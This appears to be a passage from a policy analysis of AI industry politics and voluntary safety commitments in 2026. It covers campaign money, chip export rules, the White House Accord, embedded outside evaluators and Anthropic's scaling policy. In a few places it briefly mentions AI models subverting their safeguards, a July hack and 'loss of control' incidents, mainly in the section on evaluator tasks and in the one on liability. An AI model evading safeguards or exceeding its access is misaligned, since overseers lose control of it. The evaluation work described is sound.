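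In South Carolina, the network spent $5.2 million, by Citation Needed's count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Donations may get a politician's attention without securing the politician's vote.

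Looking only at election races can also understate the influence of money, because a legislator who fears a $10 million opposition campaign may never propose a strict law. That fear now seems weaker. Hashim (2026), the editor of the newsletter Transformer, argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry groups' poor results will make members of Congress less afraid of them and that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. He does not think AI decided most people's votes. Ynet reports exit polls in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor, but voters can consider an issue important and still vote for the party they always support.

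Blocking a law remains easier than passing one. WilmerHale puts the Democrats at 55 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes. If all the Democrats supported a safety bill, it would still need votes from five of the other 45 senators, and its opponents could still seek a presidential veto. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore expects bipartisan measures, including chip export controls, to have the best chance of passing.

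### Companies on opposite sides

The AI industry is split between the two campaign networks, so it is misleading to treat it as a single lobby. Anthropic finances one, while Brockman, the president of its closest competitor, OpenAI, helped to finance the other. OpenAI itself is divided, since its employees persuaded Brockman to withhold money from a cause he had supported. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, also abandoned it in October.

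AI laboratories and cloud companies often have reason to oppose Nvidia on chip rules. American AI companies compete with foreign buyers for scarce processors, as AI Frontiers points out, so a rule putting American customers first would have helped them at Nvidia's expense. Makers of chipmaking equipment have a separate interest, because the Match Act would cut their sales without directly affecting Nvidia's.

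The companies also use different methods. In February 2026 Nvidia had no political committee, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company had committees that gave to candidates of both parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta planned to spend $65 million on elections in the states, whose legislators were writing the rules it most wanted to avoid. It also spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as much as Nvidia and more than five times as much as either Anthropic or OpenAI. Nvidia got more of what it wanted on chip policy that year than Anthropic, which had asked for the opposite policy, but Huang's access and the White House's own wish to sell chips are likelier reasons than Nvidia's higher lobbying spending.

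### Growth, China, trade and voters

Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in September 2026, and Huang let the audience listen. According to Tiền Phong, Trump said that slowing AI development could help China and praised data centres for bringing prosperity to nearby areas. Huang told him he was right and that they would not let a slowdown happen. The call shows that the two men are close, but not that Huang persuaded Trump, who had favoured rapid AI development since at least his 2025 action plan. The August calls from the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI are better evidence of company influence over safety policy, because a plan for an industry self-regulator existed before those calls and stopped afterwards.

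Other motives could explain many of the same choices. The table shows which decisions each motive would favour if it were the only one.

| Decision | Chip makers' or AI investors' wishes | Economic growth | Rivalry with China | Trade bargaining | Voters' concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the H20, April 2025 | No | No | Yes, by withholding chips | Possibly | Unclear |
| Allow the H20, then the H200 | Yes | Slightly | Yes, by gaining market share | Yes | Unclear |
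| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by speeding up AI | Not relevant | No |
| Reject a slowdown, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by speeding up AI | Not relevant | No |
| Restrict rented chips abroad, November 2026 | No | No | Yes, by withholding chips | No | Unclear |

Officials can cite rivalry with China to justify both selling chips and withholding them, which is the only reason it fits every decision. It may explain why they cared about chips, but not why they changed their minds in summer 2025. Company lobbying and trade bargaining can each explain that change, and the evidence does not clearly distinguish between them. The rule on overseas data centres counts against both as general explanations, because the government imposed it despite Nvidia's interests and Beijing's warnings. According to Eastland, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed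 that the rule be issued.

Economic growth is a better explanation for the administration's opposition to slowing down or regulating AI. In November 2025, Sacks warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). A president who had staked his economic record on the AI boom would have resisted a slowdown even without a call from Huang. This motive hardly applies to the H200, because chip makers had plenty of customers elsewhere.

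Voters' concerns did not stop the administration from pursuing its policy on state laws. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), a Republican lobbyist says the promise to "beat China" did not resonate with voters where the party most needed it to. Public opinion has changed who controls Congress, but Trump can still veto any AI law it passes, and he has so far sided with the companies that want to go faster.

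## Which costly safety constraints companies have accepted

No federal law limits how fast American companies may develop AI, so they have chosen most of their safety constraints themselves. The value of such a promise depends on what the company gives up, whom it binds, whether it lapses if rivals do not do the same, who checks it and what happens if the company breaks it. The table compares the main promises as they stood in early December 2026. The last row covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks.

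| Promise | Main cost | Whom it binds | Does it lapse if rivals do not follow? | Who checks it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditors' fees, staff and board time | Six American companies | No such condition | An auditor each company chooses | None in the text |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Staff time, exposure of secrets and mistakes | Anthropic | No such condition | The evaluators | They can complain in public |
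| Evaluators inside OpenAI | The same, with narrower access | OpenAI | No such condition | The evaluators | They can describe the limits on their work |
| Six-week training delay | Part of Anthropic's lead | Anthropic | No, but Anthropic can end it | Anthropic | None |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | Slightly slower research | Anthropic | No, but it is a trial | Anthropic | None |
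| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Possibly very large | Anthropic | Yes, since February 2026 | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports | Damage to its reputation |

Several companies share only one promise, and keeping it is a small burden. Only Anthropic has made promises that could cause it to lose much of its lead, and it can change them.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

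Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will receive their reports.

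The text set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the board committees need only "aim" to meet by 31 January, and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

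The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. It contains no penalties and no speed limit, so Gan's model predicts that laboratories would keep racing under it. A company that openly broke its commitments might still face legal trouble, because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry.

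Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they will have to do little to meet the December deadline. OpenAI counts its evaluators towards the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreement probably requires more new work from Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia. Nvidia trains some models, but its income comes from chips, and audits don't reduce chip orders if they don't limit the speed of AI development. Nvidia therefore gave up little by signing, and its decision fits Huang's view that laboratories should accept audits and keep going at full speed.

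### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. METR's team there has company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute any redaction without revealing what was removed.

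Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture's problem is that Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

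Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one requirement for evaluators, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees may not make it dependent. But it does not meet the standard proposed by a group of evaluators in an open letter, which is that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

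OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company gave four organisations separate tasks on different terms.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | May speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and test its monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
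| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

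Even employees with nothing to hide may hesitate to speak to evaluators if the company must approve the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says evaluators need interviews because staff "tell you what you're missing", and that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

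Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". He may hold a grudge, but he was also the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the July hack, so he knows what access they needed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that those investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. The agents sometimes gave them wrong or overconfident summaries. Four months is a clear improvement on six days, even with the restrictions.

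Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because no law required it, but he agrees that it falls short of what Altman promised. The only consequence for OpenAI so far has been some bad publicity.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a much more expensive promise. They defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

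Anthropic weakened this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company will no longer hold to such pauses if it believes it does not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. It now relies more on published risk reports and outside review of them instead of the firm promise. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

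An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that older versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this account, the promise was always somewhat less firm than it looked, although the employee admits that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

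A promise that depends on what rivals do can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a slowdown if each goes slowly for as long as the other does. But if every laboratory promised to pause only when in the lead, the promise would bind at most one of them at any time, and none if each believed that a rival was ahead. That belief is hard to disprove when laboratories keep their best models in-house for months.

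In June 2026, Anthropic made an offer closer to the one in the model. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it would favour a pause if several well-funded laboratories in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". Because laboratories in more than one country would have to agree, Anthropic could hardly be held to the offer without Chinese participation.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar exceptions into their frameworks a year earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said more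 loosely that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's conditions are a better safeguard than Google DeepMind's general warning, because outsiders can see when OpenAI uses the exception. They also prevent OpenAI from matching the least careful laboratory. But standards could still fall a long way if that laboratory were reckless and two companies each stayed only slightly safer than it.

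### What Anthropic's delay costs

Anthropic's delay of its next model goes beyond what its policy required. The company has moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if its safety and security improvements are not ready, according to Mynavi News. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has used the time partly to secure its systems, where it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

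Anthropic still uses its chips during the delay to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Losing part of its lead is more serious. Amodei notes that the leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay would erase nearly half of that lead.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei calls the delays "costly" and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models. The other accounts of his essay do not mention the pause.

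The 14-day wait is a much smaller burden. Suppose a new model makes Anthropic's research 10 per cent faster than the previous one did. Researchers would need 12.7 days with the new model to do what takes 14 with the old one, so the wait sets them back by little more than a day. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would set them back by about five to eight days. If a model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set them back by seven days and the longer one by 30 to 45. A wait would therefore restrain the company most when AI was speeding up its own development the most.

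OpenAI has also accepted a costly constraint that it had not promised. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Such decisions give rivals and the public little assurance, because managers could decide differently next time.

Amodei writes that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable because he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". As thezvi objects, he does not explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong.

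### The bill Anthropic circulated and the one it now describes

Anthropic has asked Congress for rules that bind the whole industry, but its first draft bill was weaker than its public proposals. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Amodei's essay in late November took a different position on each of the most criticized points. The middle column draws on The Next Web's October article on the backlash.

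| Question | Draft bill | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies, or outsiders they license |
| When can the government block a model? | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | When regulators find an unacceptable risk, including in training and internal use |
| What happens to state laws? | The bill overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

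The court test would have made the power to block a model very hard to use. A regulator would have needed proof of an imminent catastrophe, while the strongest evidence might be inside the company or appear only after release. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

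The essay suggests that critics changed Anthropic's position, or at least its public one. A revised draft of the bill would be better evidence, because an essay commits the company to less than a bill does.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, saw the draft as part of a pattern. He pointed out that Anthropic had written a second framework that was weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding requirements for models it uses internally. Anthropic wrote it to comply with SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the weaker framework is the one with legal force. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

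Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had hurt the company, including its support for SB 53, the restricted release of Mythos, its refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that they did, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them on Anthropic. Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's comment, after the signing of the Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place", a belief that would lead a company to accept only constraints that leave it in the lead.

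### Who could overrule Anthropic's managers

Anthropic's ownership structure gives its public shareholders almost no means of pressing the company to put profit first, according to Fortune's October 2026 account of its share filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost all other matters.

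The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing their voting power. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

This structure protects managers from shareholders who disagree with them, whether the managers want to slow down or speed up, because no outside shareholder could outvote them. The trust could replace most of the directors, so its independence matters more than any written policy commitment. The structure does not remove the pressure to keep customers who might leave for a better model, or to grow enough to keep funding from Amazon and Google.

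The filing warns investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic down. This makes caution easier to defend in court, because shareholders who lost money on a delayed model would find it hard to claim they were misled, but it does not require the company to be cautious. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for ignoring that purpose, which excludes members of the public who might be harmed by a dangerous model.

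### When a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

Amodei wants AI labs to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to supply less is a classic example because it keeps prices up.

Suppose two laboratories are each about to release a model that does for $60 work that now costs customers $100. If the laboratories agree to wait three months, customers will pay $10 billion during the delay for work that would have cost them $6 billion. Customers lose that $4 billion whether or not the laboratories use the time for safety tests. A court would have difficulty telling whether the laboratories agreed to the delay for safety or for profit.

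Courts have also been unsympathetic to competitors who say that competition is dangerous. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court ruled that this did not excuse the members' agreement to avoid it. An earlier case shows why judges are wary, since it involved an agreement about the pace of technology that had allegedly made the public less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution.

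Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. Musk, for example, endorsed Amodei's call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow. Anthropic's later delay is less of a legal problem because the law does not stop a company from slowing down alone.

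Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman is right about most of what the companies have accepted so far. They can admit evaluators, publish risk reports and compare testing methods without agreeing on when to release anything. The Accord's signatories have already promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Only a joint limit on speed, the part of Amodei's plan that would cost the most, clearly needs legal protection.

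In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on an antitrust exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could separate topics that companies can safely discuss, such as incident reports, from dangerous ones, such as release dates and prices. But private plaintiffs, such as subscribers, could still sue even if a regulator promised not to. An exemption would prevent those lawsuits but could also protect a real cartel.

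If a law set the limit, companies would not face this choice. Companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other, and legislators can consider the customers the delay would hurt.

### Making safety pay

Companies would not need to make as many safety promises if caution were profitable. A May 2026 CNAS paper on AI revenue considers four measures that could make caution profitable: transparency, liability, insurance and procurement.

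Transparency helps when customers can compare companies. That is hard now because OpenAI's four evaluators examine different things on different terms, and Anthropic's evaluators work under three levels of access. Required risk reports would give customers more to compare, but thezvi doubts that any wording of the requirement could prevent a reluctant company from complying only in form. Common tests, chosen by someone other than the companies, would make the reports harder to manipulate.

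Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes. Suppose an extra test costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. The test prevents $20 million of expected harm, so a company that always had to pay for its accidents would run it. If victims could prove their case only one time in four, the test would save the company only $5 million, and the company would skip it. Better records of what models do would help victims prove their case, which would strengthen liability even if the law stayed the same.

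Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulation. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November will soon test that rule. The state's attorney general described the July hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the state wins, OpenAI may pay more for those incidents than any of its voluntary commitments has cost it. Liability is a weaker safeguard against a catastrophe, since no company can lose more than it owns.

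Insurance replaces an uncertain future loss with an annual bill. If an insurer charged $20 million to cover the accident risk above and gave a $10 million discount to a company that ran the extra test, the discount would immediately cover roughly the whole cost of the test. The insurer would have to verify that the company ran it, which is another use for independent evaluators. But insurers base prices on past losses, and there are none from an AI catastrophe. They also cap payouts, so a policy with a $1 billion limit gives a company no reason to prevent the part of a loss above that limit.

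Procurement is the quickest of the four because a large customer can change its terms without a new law. The federal government could buy AI only from companies that had met the Accord's deadlines and published their auditors' findings. This would give the Accord the penalty it lacks, and would matter most to companies that depend on government contracts.

A government can also use its purchases to weaken the limits companies set. Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance, while rivals signed broader agreements with the Pentagon. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026. The restrictions covered how customers use a model, not how safely a company builds it, but other laboratories will have noticed that Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.
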